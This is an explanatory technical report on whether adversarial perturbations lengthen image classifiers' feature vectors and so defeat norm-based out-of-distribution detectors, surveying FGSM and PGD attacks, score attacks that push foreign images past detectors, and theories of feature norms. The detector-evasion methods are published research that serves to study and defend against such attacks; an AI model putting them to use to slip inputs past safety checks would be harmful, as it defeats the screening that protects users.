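# Feature norms under adversarial attack, and when out-of-distribution scores that use them fail

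## What are adversarial perturbations, feature norms and out-of-distribution scores?

An out-of-distribution detector decides whether an input resembles a neural network's training data. Classifiers need one because they assign every input to a known class, even a picture of something they have no class for. Inside the network, each image becomes a list of numbers called a feature vector. Many detectors use the length, or norm, of this vector, which is usually greater for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, usually too small to see, computed to change the network's output.

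Suppose a classifier sorts images into ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and a detector screens each image first. The detector is of the kind proposed in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2022). It measures the length of the image's feature vector and rejects the image if the length is below a threshold. A photograph of a house number gives a short vector, so the detector rejects it. An attacker then changes the pixels by a few brightness levels. The photograph looks the same to a person, but its feature vector is now longer than the threshold, so the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it a truck.

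That example is invented, but part of it has been measured. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that a small classifier gave adversarially attacked handwritten digits larger representations, at every layer, than it gave the originals. Rotated digits, which are unfamiliar but not adversarial, tended to give smaller representations in the later layers. The experiment supports the claim that an attack can increase feature norms. It doesn't show whether an attacked out-of-distribution image would get past a norm-based detector, because the attacked digits started as familiar images and no such detector was run on them.

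### Length and direction

Write h for the feature vector. Unless the text names another layer, h holds the activations of the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. Its length, the feature norm ‖h‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, from h, a weight vector wₖ for class k and a constant bₖ (the bias):

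zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ = ‖wₖ‖ ‖h‖ cos θₖ + bₖ

Here θₖ is the angle between h and wₖ. Software computes a logit with the first form. The second form, which Yu and colleagues also use (without the bias), separates the feature vector's length from its direction.

A toy case with two features and two classes makes the difference visible. Let h = (3, 4), so that ‖h‖ = 5, let the class weights be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the biases be zero. The logits are 3 and 4. The softmax function, which exponentiates the logits and rescales them to add up to 1, gives the second class a probability of 73%. Double the vector to (6, 8) and both angles stay the same. The logits become 6 and 8, the second class still wins, and its probability rises to 88%. More length has bought more confidence in the same answer. (This is also, in brief, why training lengthens the vectors of familiar inputs: the usual loss rewards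 probabilities close to 1.)

A score that uses only the angles would not have noticed the doubling. A score that contains ‖h‖ as a factor would have.

Some papers use "feature norm" for a different quantity from this one. Convolutional networks produce stacks of two-dimensional grids called feature maps. Yu and colleagues set the negative entries of each grid to zero, compute the length of each grid, and average those lengths over the stack. The idea is the same, but the resulting number is different, and they often compute it earlier in the network.

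### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, defined the detection problem in a way that later papers have largely kept. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the network's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The labels depend on what the network was trained on, so CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, can be ID in one experiment and OOD in another.

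An OOD score assigns one number to each input, and a threshold on that number decides whether the input is treated as in-distribution (ID) or OOD. In this report, a high score means the input looks ID. Some papers plot distance from the training data instead, where a high value means the input looks OOD, so the sign has to be flipped to match.

Liang and colleagues treat ID inputs as the positives. The true-positive rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts. Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, then report the false-positive rate at that threshold, called FPR95. The other standard measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. An AUROC of 50% is equivalent to guessing, and a lower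 value means the detector tends to score OOD inputs above ID inputs.

In a hypothetical example, one of twenty ID images has a feature norm of 8, and the others have norms of 12, 13, 14 and so on up to 30. A threshold of 12 accepts nineteen of the twenty, or 95%. Ten OOD images have norms of 4.5, 5.5, 6.5, 7.5, 8.5, 9.5, 10.5, 11.5, 13.5 and 16.5, so two of them reach the threshold. The ID image has the larger norm in 187 of the 200 possible ID–OOD pairs. The table shows what happens if an attacker increases every OOD feature norm by the same amount without changing the ID images or the threshold.

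| Length added to each OOD vector | OOD images accepted (FPR95) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 93.5% |
| 4 | 6 of 10 (60%) | 82.5% |
| 12 | 10 of 10 (100%) | 45.5% |

In the middle row, the detector now accepts most of the foreign images, although its AUROC is still a moderate 82.5%. Many foreign images can pass despite a high AUROC even without an attacker. Liang and colleagues tested the plain softmax score, the probability of the top class, on one CIFAR-10 network, with cropped images from another collection as the foreign data. They measured an AUROC of 95.3% but an FPR95 of 34.7%, so about a third of the foreign images passed.

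### Perturbations within a pixel budget

Digital images usually store each colour value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/255 apart. A pixel budget ε limits how far each value may move. With ε = 8/255, an attacker may change every red, green and blue value at once, each by up to eight levels in either direction. This limit is a bound on the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, which is the size of its largest entry. That norm measures the change to the image and is separate from the feature norm.

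*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes can have large effects. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, an attacker can raise each value by ε where its weight is positive and lower it by ε where its weight is negative. The sum then grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with m = 0.1 and ε = 8/255 the sum grows by about 9.6, although no value changes by more than 3.2% of its range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in the sum.

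Deep networks are not plain sums, but the same authors argued that they behave linearly enough for the trick to carry over. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient of the loss L, which gives for each pixel the direction that makes the classifier's error worse, and takes one full-sized step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image and y its correct label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

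xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

where Π pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge. The attack often starts from a random point inside the budget. *Killing it with Zero-Shot* (2025), which attacks detectors with budgets of 4/255 and 2/255, sets the step to 2.5 ε divided by the number of steps. The steps together can cover two and a half budgets, enough to cross the allowed range from one edge to the other.

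PGD became the standard test partly because of an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. They restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better. FGSM takes less compute but is weaker. The two attacks can move the same image to quite different points, so a result about feature norms under one may not hold under the other.

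### Attacking the label or attacking the score

L in either formula need not be the classifier's loss. If it is, the perturbation is a label attack, which aims for a wrong class, and any change in ‖h‖ is a side effect. If the attacker replaces that loss with the OOD score and pushes the score up or down, the perturbation is a score attack. Against a detector that thresholds the norm, a score attack would climb the gradient of ‖h‖ directly, so a longer vector is the intended result. When label attacks lengthen the vector, the increase needs an explanation because they don't target the norm.

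In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) ran score attacks on a large vision transformer. The detector's score was the negative of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class average relative to the spread of the training features. CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, was the familiar data, and CIFAR-10 was foreign. In one example, a tiny perturbation reduced an airplane's distance from about 2,800, typical of foreign images, to about 600, well inside the familiar range. Attacking 128 foreign images with a budget of 1/255 lowered AUROC from 97.98% to 41.33%.

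An attacker can also make familiar images look foreign. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, attacked both familiar and foreign images, again with a budget of 1/255 and ten steps. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC of the softmax score dropped from 91.61% to 10.34%. This result is hard to compare with Fort's, which looks less severe, because Fort perturbed only the foreign images and the networks and datasets differed.

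Chen and colleagues also tried ordinary label attacks on ID images and counted how many the detectors rejected. At the 95% threshold, a detector rejects 5% of clean ID images by construction. The softmax score rejected 10.75% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images, about twice the clean rate. On CIFAR-100 it rejected only 0.06%, far below the clean rate, even though the attacks did not target the detector. Chen and colleagues regard acceptance as correct because a slightly altered photograph of a cat still belongs with the cat photographs. Anyone who also wants the detector to flag attacks would want these images rejected.

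A detector that works against attackers who ignore it may still fail against those who try to evade it. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), a Mahalanobis detector flagged every attacked image when the attack didn't account for it, but none once the attacker also minimised the Mahalanobis distance. A second detector, fitted on separate data, failed in the same way, so the attacker did not need to know the exact parameters. These perturbations were large, with a Euclidean length of about 12. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 allows a length of at most about 1.7 on an image of the same size.

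### Where the norm is read

Many networks, especially transformers, use layer normalisation, which removes most of the information in a vector's length. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) shows that the result always has a norm of exactly √d, where d is the number of entries. For example, the vector (2, 4, 4, 6) becomes roughly (−1.41, 0, 0, 1.41), whose norm is 2. The vector (20, 40, 40, 60), which is ten times as long, gives the same result. An attack that only lengthened the vector before this step, without changing its direction, would therefore not change the step's output.

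In practice the norm is only nearly constant. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) analyses the full operation, which also multiplies each entry by a learned gain, adds a learned bias and includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. The gains stretch the sphere of possible outputs into an ellipsoid, so outputs are longer in some directions than in others. Averaging over image patches after the normalisation makes the norm vary more, because the average of equally long vectors is shorter when they point in different directions.

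Before the normalisation, the vector's length can vary. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* that the common design that normalises each block's input puts no upper bound on the running sum passed from block to block, and very large activations can build up in it. They also study designs that hold the norm constant from layer to layer, where a perturbation could not lengthen the vector as it passes through the network.

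Knowing that a network uses layer normalisation somewhere is therefore not enough to tell whether a given norm can carry a signal. Kang and colleagues trained small networks with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation and with neither, and in all of them representations tended to shrink as inputs became less like the training data. They measured the features after the next set of weights had acted on them, where lengths can differ again. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined the vectors from which large ImageNet models compute their class scores. The norms varied widely between and within classes in a SwinV2 transformer, but in a vision transformer with a different training recipe they varied only about as much as a Gaussian model of the features predicts.

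Raw norms can therefore be compared only at the same layer of the same model. A norm of 30 in one network and 12 in another may differ only because of the width of the layer or the scale of its weights. To compare the shape of feature distributions across models, Müller and Hein first subtract the class averages from the features and divide by the standard deviation, which removes the difference in scale. For attacks, the appropriate comparison is between an image and its perturbed copy at the same layer, and "norm inflation" means that the copy has the larger norm there.

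Even within one network, whether feature norms can distinguish out-of-distribution images from familiar ones can depend on the layer. In a ResNet18 that Yu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, out-of-distribution images produced large norms in the last block and were hard to tell from CIFAR-10 images. One block earlier, the same images produced small norms and were easier to distinguish.

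## Why do familiar inputs usually have larger feature norms?

The toy classifier in the last section suggests that training lengthens the vectors of familiar images because the usual loss, cross-entropy, rewards confidence. *DAVIS* (2026), which builds a detector from the strongest activations, gives a similar account, in which training makes familiar images produce strong responses while unfamiliar images produce weaker, more uniform ones. In its measurements, the mean, spread and maximum of the activations were higher for ID images in most feature dimensions.

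Growth in feature norms during training doesn't fully explain why familiar inputs usually have larger norms. In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) trained a network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Its feature norms fell during training, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images remained. The three main explanations for this gap are based on classifier confidence, contrastive training and the geometry of the weights.

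### The norm as a hidden classifier's confidence

Park and colleagues start from a network with ReLU activations, which keep positive values and set negative ones to zero. For a given image, each ReLU unit therefore multiplies its input by either 1 or 0. Ignoring biases, the logits are then C h, where h is the output of a hidden layer and C is a single matrix that combines all the later layers. At the last hidden layer, C is the matrix of class weights. At earlier layers, C changes from image to image because different images switch off different units.

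Next they replace every entry of C with its sign, +1 or −1. The rows bₖ of the new matrix define a "hidden classifier", whose score for class k is

sₖ = bₖ · h = Σᵢ bₖᵢ hᵢ

Each term is at most |hᵢ|, so no class score can exceed the sum of the absolute values, which is the L1 norm, ‖h‖₁, another measure of a vector's length. A class score equals the L1 norm if bₖ has a plus sign for each active unit in h and a minus sign for each silent one.

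Suppose a layer has four units, the truck class has the signs (+, −, +, −), and the cat class has the signs (+, +, −, −). A photograph of a truck produces h = (3, 0, 4, 0). Its hidden score for "truck" is 3 + 4 = 7, the same as its L1 norm. An unfamiliar image produces h = (1, 2, 1, 1). It scores 1 − 2 + 1 − 1 = −1 for "truck" and 1 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 1 for "cat", so its best score is 1, although its L1 norm is 5.

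The norm and the confidence agree for the truck and disagree for the unfamiliar image. Park and colleagues prove a limit on the disagreement:

0 ≤ ‖h‖₁ − sₖ ≤ maxᵢ |hᵢ| × Σᵢ |sign(hᵢ) − bₖᵢ|

Training narrows this gap for familiar images, because making the signs match the correct class is one way to raise its logit, but nothing narrows it for unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar image could therefore have a large feature norm but little hidden confidence if its signs match no class. The supplement to *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* rules this out by assuming that the unfamiliar input's best hidden score is lower than that of every familiar input by more than the possible mismatch, which is a strong assumption. Park and colleagues rely on earlier theory about classifiers, which has its own conditions, for the claim that unfamiliar inputs produce low confidence.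 Their account therefore explains smaller norms by lower hidden confidence, but leaves open why that confidence is lower for unfamiliar inputs.

The proof also concerns the L1 norm, but many detectors use the Euclidean norm. Park and colleagues connect the two with a general inequality. Under that inequality, the L1 norm in a layer of 512 units can still be anywhere from 1 to about 22.6 times the Euclidean norm, so the two can rank the same images quite differently.

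The derivation was tested by training a network with five hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and computing the hidden classifier at each layer. During training, the hidden classifiers became more accurate and more certain, while the sign mismatch and the difference between the norm and the top score both fell. These results are decent evidence for the half of the argument that concerns alignment on familiar images, which training affects directly.

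### Training with meaningless labels

The derivation does not depend on what the labels mean, so if it is right, the norm should detect foreign images after any training that forces the network to tell images apart. Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under five labelling schemes. They used the L1 norm of the last hidden layer as the score and six other image collections as foreign data.

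| Labels during training | Does the norm separate foreign images from the training images? | Does this carry over to new CIFAR-10 images? |
|---|---|---|
| The ten ordinary classes | Yes | Yes |
| One class per image, with altered copies of each image | Yes | Yes |
| One class per image, no altered copies | Yes | No |
| Random labels, 0 or 1 | Yes | No |
| The same label for every image | No | Nothing to carry over |

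Even when the labels were random and the network could only memorise them, the feature norm separated the training images from foreign ones. It also separated new photographs from foreign images, but only when images with the same label had something in common.

Park and colleagues also measured how evenly each unit divides the familiar images into those that activate it and those that don't. A unit that is active for half of the images has the highest possible entropy, and one that is always active or always inactive has zero. Training raised this entropy in the four networks trained to tell images apart, and the norm's AUROC also rose. When every image had the same label, the activation patterns became nearly the same for every image.

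Entropy grew more in deeper layers, and detection was better there. This doesn't fit easily with the result of Yu and colleagues, whose ResNet18 separated foreign images better at the second-to-last block than at the last. The networks and training methods differed, so the best layer may depend on them.

### The negative-aware norm

The hidden classifier also suggests that an ordinary norm misses information about inactive units. The score for the correct class is the sum of the activations with a plus sign minus the sum of those with a minus sign. Training can raise this score by increasing the activations of the plus units or by reducing those of the minus units to zero. A ReLU unit's output cannot go below zero, so an inactive unit adds nothing to the norm, and the norm does not measure how many units an image makes inactive.

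Park and colleagues therefore divide the L1 norm by the number of active units, which they write as ‖h‖₀:

NAN(h) = ‖h‖₁ / ‖h‖₀

With ReLU units, the negative-aware norm (NAN) is the average activation of the units that are on. The vectors (3, 0, 4, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 1) both have an L1 norm of 7, but their negative-aware norms are 3.5 and 1.75.

The benefit depends heavily on the layer. Some networks carry a projection head, a small extra network on top of the main one, and the supplement compares its hidden layer with the average-pooling layer of networks that have no such head. These are the AUROCs, averaged over several foreign collections:

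| Familiar data and layer | L1 norm | Negative-aware norm |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average pooling | 93.27% | 93.56% |
| CIFAR-10, projection head | 92.43% | 94.94% |
| ImageNet, average pooling | 87.09% | 86.33% |
| ImageNet, projection head | 57.99% | 92.32% |

In the ImageNet projection head, the plain norm detected out-of-distribution inputs hardly better than guessing, but dividing it by the number of active units made it useful. At the ImageNet pooling layer, the same division made detection slightly worse. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because pooling mixes units from across the image, which makes it harder for the network to deactivate them.

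The 57.99% result fits the theory poorly. If the L1 norm is a hidden classifier's confidence, that confidence barely distinguished familiar from unfamiliar inputs in this layer. Müller and Hein raise a different objection to the negative-aware norm: natural OOD images, such as those in NINCO, tend to have larger feature norms than ImageNet images.

### Why contrastive training lengthens vectors

Contrastive training uses no class labels. It makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it, and trains the network to give the copies similar feature vectors and other images dissimilar ones. If h and h′ are the vectors of the two copies, the measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

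cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Although the division removes both lengths, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found in *CSI* that the norm still carries information about whether an input is familiar. After contrastive training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 images had longer vectors than CIFAR-100 images, and the norm separated the two datasets better as training went on. In tests that treated one CIFAR-10 class as familiar and the other nine as foreign, the norm reached an average AUROC of 92.70%, against 90.12% for the cosine similarity to the nearest training image. Their CSI score multiplies the norm by this similarity.

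They explain the effect as a shortcut, since lengthening the vectors is an easy way to lower the loss. In the main text, they attribute this to the denominator of the cosine. That can't be right as stated. A larger denominator alone would reduce the similarity of the two copies, which the loss is meant to increase, and the numerator grows by the same factor anyway. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, and doubling both vectors leaves it unchanged.

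Tack and colleagues offer a better version in the appendix, though only as a suspicion. If both vectors grow while the distance between them stays the same, that distance becomes smaller relative to their length. Adding 10 to every entry of the example gives (13, 14) and (14, 13), which raises the cosine similarity to about 0.997. But adding a shared component also turns the two vectors towards each other, and the loss falls because of this turning, not because the vectors are longer.

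Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, confirm the observation and correct the reason. Because cosine similarity ignores length, moving h along its own direction changes nothing, so the gradient has no component in that direction. It always points sideways, at a right angle to h. A sideways step of size s gives a new length by Pythagoras:

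‖h_new‖² = ‖h‖² + s²

A vector of length 5 that takes a sideways step of length 1 turns and also grows slightly, to √26, or about 5.1. This growth is a by-product of turning in steps of finite size, and it slows training. The gradient of the similarity term has size sin φ / ‖h‖, where φ is the angle between the two copies, so longer vectors receive smaller updates. They also turn less for an update of a given size. Together, these effects make the gain in similarity per step inversely proportional to the square of the norm.

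Every update adds some length to feature vectors, so vectors for content that appears often in training should grow the most. This may be why familiar inputs have larger norms. Draganov and colleagues tested the effect of frequency in a simulation with four classes, in which one class supplied about half the examples, the next about a quarter, and so on. The average norm grew larger for frequent classes than for rare ones.

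The same pattern appeared in real images. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave slightly smaller norms to new CIFAR-10 images than to the training images, and much smaller norms to CIFAR-100 images. When networks were trained on CIFAR-100 instead, CIFAR-10 images got the much smaller norms, so the effect isn't peculiar to CIFAR-100 images. Images with larger norms also tended to be classified more accurately, and human labellers tended to agree more about them.

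The formula doesn't prove these results, because it treats each feature vector as a point that can move freely. A network produces all of its vectors from one shared set of weights, so an update for one image changes the vectors of others. An earlier workshop paper, *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss* (2024), reported growing norms during CIFAR-10 training for several methods. In the 2025 experiments, however, suitable weight decay made the norms fall gradually, and with one method they could shrink even without it, so the norm can't be a simple count of updates. Draganov and colleagues leave open whether anyone can prove a bound linking an input's norm to its distance from the training data.

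### Vectors that shrink from layer to layer

Kang and colleagues attribute the smaller representations of unfamiliar inputs to a mismatch between the features and the weights. A weight matrix stretches inputs most along certain directions, its leading singular vectors. For example, a matrix might multiply the first entry of a vector by 3 and the second by 0.1. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, but the first comes out with length 3 and the second with length 1.8. If training fits the leading directions to familiar images, unfamiliar ones will tend to lose length relative to them at each layer. An input that lost 40% of its relative length at every layer would have about 13% left after four.

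Kang and colleagues measured two ratios, using rotated digits for a small MNIST network and noisy images for a CIFAR-10 ResNet20. Write h for the features at some layer and W for the weights that act on them next. One ratio compares the average size of the result for shifted and for training-distribution inputs:

average of ‖W h‖² over shifted inputs / average of ‖W h‖² over training-distribution inputs

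These are squared lengths, so a ratio of 0.25 means about half the length. In the later layers, the ratio fell steadily as rotation or noise increased, and the drop grew from layer to layer.

The other ratio measures the overlap directly, as the share of ‖h‖² that remains after projecting h onto the leading singular vectors of W. In the example above, the share is 100% for (1, 0) and 36% for (0.6, 0.8). This share also fell as the shift increased. The same trends appeared in an ImageNet ResNet50 on sketches and artistic renditions. The two declines occurred together, as the explanation requires, but Kang and colleagues did not test whether changing the overlap alone would change the norm.

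In Kang and colleagues' account, the low confidence that Park and colleagues take from other work would have the same cause as the small feature norm. When ‖W h‖ is small, the constant biases dominate the output. Kang and colleagues found that the biases alone produced close to the best prediction one can make without seeing the input. For a problem with ten balanced classes, that prediction is 10% for each class.

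### What the theorems prove

Kang and colleagues support the experiments with theory for a simplified network. It has L layers, ReLU activations and no biases, and its single output f(x) should be positive for one class and negative for the other. Such a network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant.

Proposition 4.1 gives a lower bound on the norms of familiar inputs. Suppose the trained network classifies every training example with a margin of at least γ, meaning that the output has the correct sign and a size of at least γ. Suppose also that no layer can stretch a vector by more than a factor of C₀^(1/L), so that all L layers together stretch it by at most C₀. With high probability over the choice of training data, the average norm at any layer j then satisfies

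E‖hⱼ‖ ≥ (γ − error) / C₀

and the error shrinks as the training set grows. The reasoning is simple. If the remaining layers can stretch a vector at most fourfold and the output must reach 1, the vector must already have a length of at least 1/4. This explains why familiar vectors can't be very short. It places no limit on unfamiliar ones.

Theorem 4.1 is about unfamiliar inputs. It relies on earlier work on gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In this setting, training tends towards the smallest weights that still give every training example its margin. For deep, wide networks such weights are almost rank-one, so each layer responds to little more than one input direction and ignores the rest. If the unfamiliar features at any layer have an average component of at most ε in the special direction, the output satisfies, up to a constant factor,

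E|f(x)| ≤ C₀ (ε + C₂^(−1/L) √((L+1)/L))

where C₂ is another constant. Kang and colleagues take this to mean that the output collapses unless the features stay inside a narrow space at every layer.

As printed, the bound alone doesn't force unfamiliar outputs to be smaller. When ε = 0, the second term remains and approaches 1 as the network gets deeper, so the upper limit on the output approaches C₀. But C₀ must be at least 1 for the network to reach a margin of 1 on inputs of length at most 1, so this limit is no lower than the margin on the training data. The bound also applies to the final output, not the penultimate feature vector, which could be long and still have little effect on the output.

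The theorem's setting is also narrow. Practical networks have biases, train for a finite number of steps and often use normalisation layers. They also sort images into many classes, and ten classes need more than one direction. The theorem also assumes that unfamiliar features miss the special direction. Kang and colleagues call this a hypothesis, because training never optimises the network for such inputs. Their measurements are better evidence for the shrinking than the theorem is.

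### Strong responses and typical inputs

In all three explanations, the norm depends on how strongly the trained weights respond to an input. Park and colleagues describe this as agreement between active units and class weights, and Kang and colleagues as overlap with the directions that the weights amplify. Draganov and colleagues attribute it to repeated updates that build up the response to common content. None of these quantities estimates how probable the input is under the training distribution.

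An input's feature norm does not always reflect how typical the input is. In the homogeneous network, which has no biases, doubling every pixel value doubles the feature vector at every layer. If the training images all had ordinary brightness, the doubled image is less typical than the original, yet its norm is twice as large. In the network trained on random labels, new CIFAR-10 photographs came from the same distribution as the training images but did not have the larger norms of the memorised images.

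Familiar inputs usually produce the strongest activations because training fitted the weights to them, but other inputs can do so too. Adding noise to face photographs increased their feature norms in an age-predicting network, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles. Kang and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the larger norms of their attacked digits, which is that the attack may have aligned the features more closely with the weights.

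## Do adversarial perturbations really increase feature norms?

A perturbation can change a classifier's prediction without lengthening the feature vector. In the toy classifier with class weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector (3, 4) has length 5 and belongs to the second class. Each of the following three moves switches the label to the first class. Moving the vector to (4.1, 4) raises its length to 5.7, moving it to (3, 2.9) lowers the length to 4.2, and moving it to (4, 3) leaves the length at 5.

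So we can't infer from a successful label attack whether the norm rose or fell. We have to measure the norm directly, but much of the published evidence is about related quantities, such as the number of active features or the largest single activation, which can rise while the norm falls.

### Handwritten digits under a one-step attack

The most direct measurement is in an appendix by Kang and colleagues, who used FGSM to attack a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on MNIST digits. A normalised measure of the representation's size was larger under attack at every layer. The predictions for attacked digits were also further from the best constant guess than those for ordinary digits, and so more confident by this measure.

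This evidence comes from one small network, one easy dataset and one single-step attack. The result is a plot without numbers, and the appendix doesn't state the pixel budget, which matters a lot for MNIST. The images are mostly black, and a black pixel can only get brighter. If the budget is 0.3, a common choice for this dataset, changing all 784 pixels by that amount gives a perturbation of length 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, while the digit itself typically has a length of about 9. With a budget of 8/255, the perturbation would be only 0.9 long. A large perturbation could therefore lengthen the feature vector just by making the image brighter, even if it weren't optimised.

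Comparing FGSM with random changes of the same size would separate the two effects, but the appendix doesn't do this. The concern is plausible because noise alone lengthened the feature vectors in the age-predicting network. Kang and colleagues offer alignment with the weights only as "one potential reason" for the increase and didn't test it.

### Moving further than noise

*The Odds are Odd* (2019) also compares attacks with random noise, but it measures how far a perturbation moves the feature vector rather than the feature norm. This distance is ‖Δ‖, where Δ is the attacked vector minus the clean one. Iterative attacks moved the features much further than random noise of about the same size did.

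A long move need not make the vector longer. The new length satisfies

‖h + Δ‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h · Δ + ‖Δ‖²

The last term always increases the squared length, but the middle term can decrease it. In the toy example, moving from (3, 4) to (3, 2.9) gives Δ = (0, −1.1). The middle term is then −8.8 and the last is 1.2, so the squared length drops from 25 to about 17.4. A move at a right angle to h would lengthen the vector, as the sideways steps in contrastive training do.

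*The Odds are Odd* also reports that much of the features' movement was along the wrong class's weight vector minus the original class's. The features gained what supports the wrong class and lost what supports the original one. The gain tends to lengthen the feature vector and the loss tends to shorten it, so the net effect on the norm depends on their sizes.

### Channels in a ResNet-18

In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked at both sides of this exchange in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The layer has 512 channels, and the network averages each one over the image and passes the averages to the last linear layer.

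They sorted the channels by their weight for the true class and compared clean images with images attacked by 20 steps of PGD, which reduced accuracy to 0%. The perturbation budget was probably 8/255, as in their main tests. Clean images activated the channels with positive weights strongly and often, while attacked images amplified the channels with negative weights. Yan (2022) adds in a later thesis, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms*, that the attacks also under-activate the channels with positive weights.

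The amplified channels hurt the correct prediction, but some presumably also help the wrong one, because a channel that lowers the score for "cat" may raise the score for "dog".

Many channels rise in these plots, but that doesn't show that the feature norm grew, because Yan and colleagues divided the average activations by their largest value before plotting them. If they did this separately for clean and attacked images, as their description suggests, the plots don't show the overall scale. Suppose the clean averages are (10, 5, 1) and the attacked ones are (5, 4, 3). Dividing gives (1, 0.5, 0.1) and (1, 0.8, 0.6). The second and third channels seem to rise sharply, although the norm of the original vector fell from 11.2 to 7.1.

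Yan and colleagues cite earlier work by Bai and colleagues in which attacked images activated the channels more uniformly than clean ones. Spreading the same total activation over more channels lowers the Euclidean norm. For example, (8, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have an L1 norm of 8, but their Euclidean norms are 8 and 4. If an attack flattens the pattern, it could therefore raise the L1 norm that one detector uses while lowering the Euclidean norm that another uses on the same image.

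### Counting active features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) counted how many features an image activates in an ImageNet ResNet18. Here, a "feature" is a direction in the space of activations, not an entry of h. A network can represent more of these directions than it has units, which is called "superposition". Gorton and Lewis found the directions by training sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of learned directions while using only a few at a time.

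They trained two kinds. One always uses a fixed number of features, such as 8, 16 or 32. The counts below vary, so they must come from the other kind, in which a feature is active whenever its input passes a learned threshold. Each count is an average over 100,000 images, with its ratio to the clean count in brackets.

| Part of the network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 (1.28×) | 40.4 (1.12×) |
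| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 (1.29×) | 42.1 (1.28×) |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 (1.10×) | 75.9 (1.23×) |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 (1.03×) | 101.5 (1.39×) |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 (1.02×) | 351.4 (2.79×) |

The effect of FGSM fades with depth, while that of PGD grows. At stage 4, the closest stage to the penultimate vector, FGSM hardly changes the count. In the MNIST experiment, by contrast, FGSM was the attack that produced larger representations at every layer. The two results neither contradict nor corroborate each other, because the experiments measured different things in very different networks.

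Gorton and Lewis don't state the budget of either attack. They report an FGSM increase of about 1.3× through stage 3, which doesn't match their own counts. They also give the widths of the four stages as 256 to 2,048, which are the widths of a ResNet-50 (a standard ResNet18 has 64 to 512). These problems would complicate any attempt to reproduce the jump at stage 4, but they don't eliminate it.

Having 2.79 times as many features would make the vector √2.79, or about 1.67, times as long if the features were all perpendicular and equally strong. If each feature were also only 60% as strong as before, the length would stay about the same, and if the features were weaker still, it would fall.

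A larger norm might also raise the count, since lengthening h without changing its direction would push more features past their thresholds. Or the attacked vector may be unusual, so that an autoencoder fitted to ordinary images needs many directions to describe it. The jump under PGD could therefore occur with a large increase in the norm or with none.

### Attacks that shrink activations

The clearest signs of shrinking come from an older attack. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, perturbed ImageNet images to fool a VGG network by minimising

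c ‖r‖₁ + L(f(x₀ + r), y)

where x₀ is the original image, r the perturbation, y a wrong label and c a constant. FGSM and PGD may use their whole pixel budget. This attack pays for every change to the image, so it has to trade a stronger wrong answer against a larger perturbation.

The attacked images got much lower logits. On average, about one class per ordinary image had a logit above 20, compared with 0.01 classes per attacked image. The network still gave the wrong class a probability of more than 90%, because the other logits fell even further. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so high confidence does not prove that activations are large. With two classes, for example, logits of 25 and 22 give the leading class a probability of 95%, and logits of 12 and 8 give it 98%.

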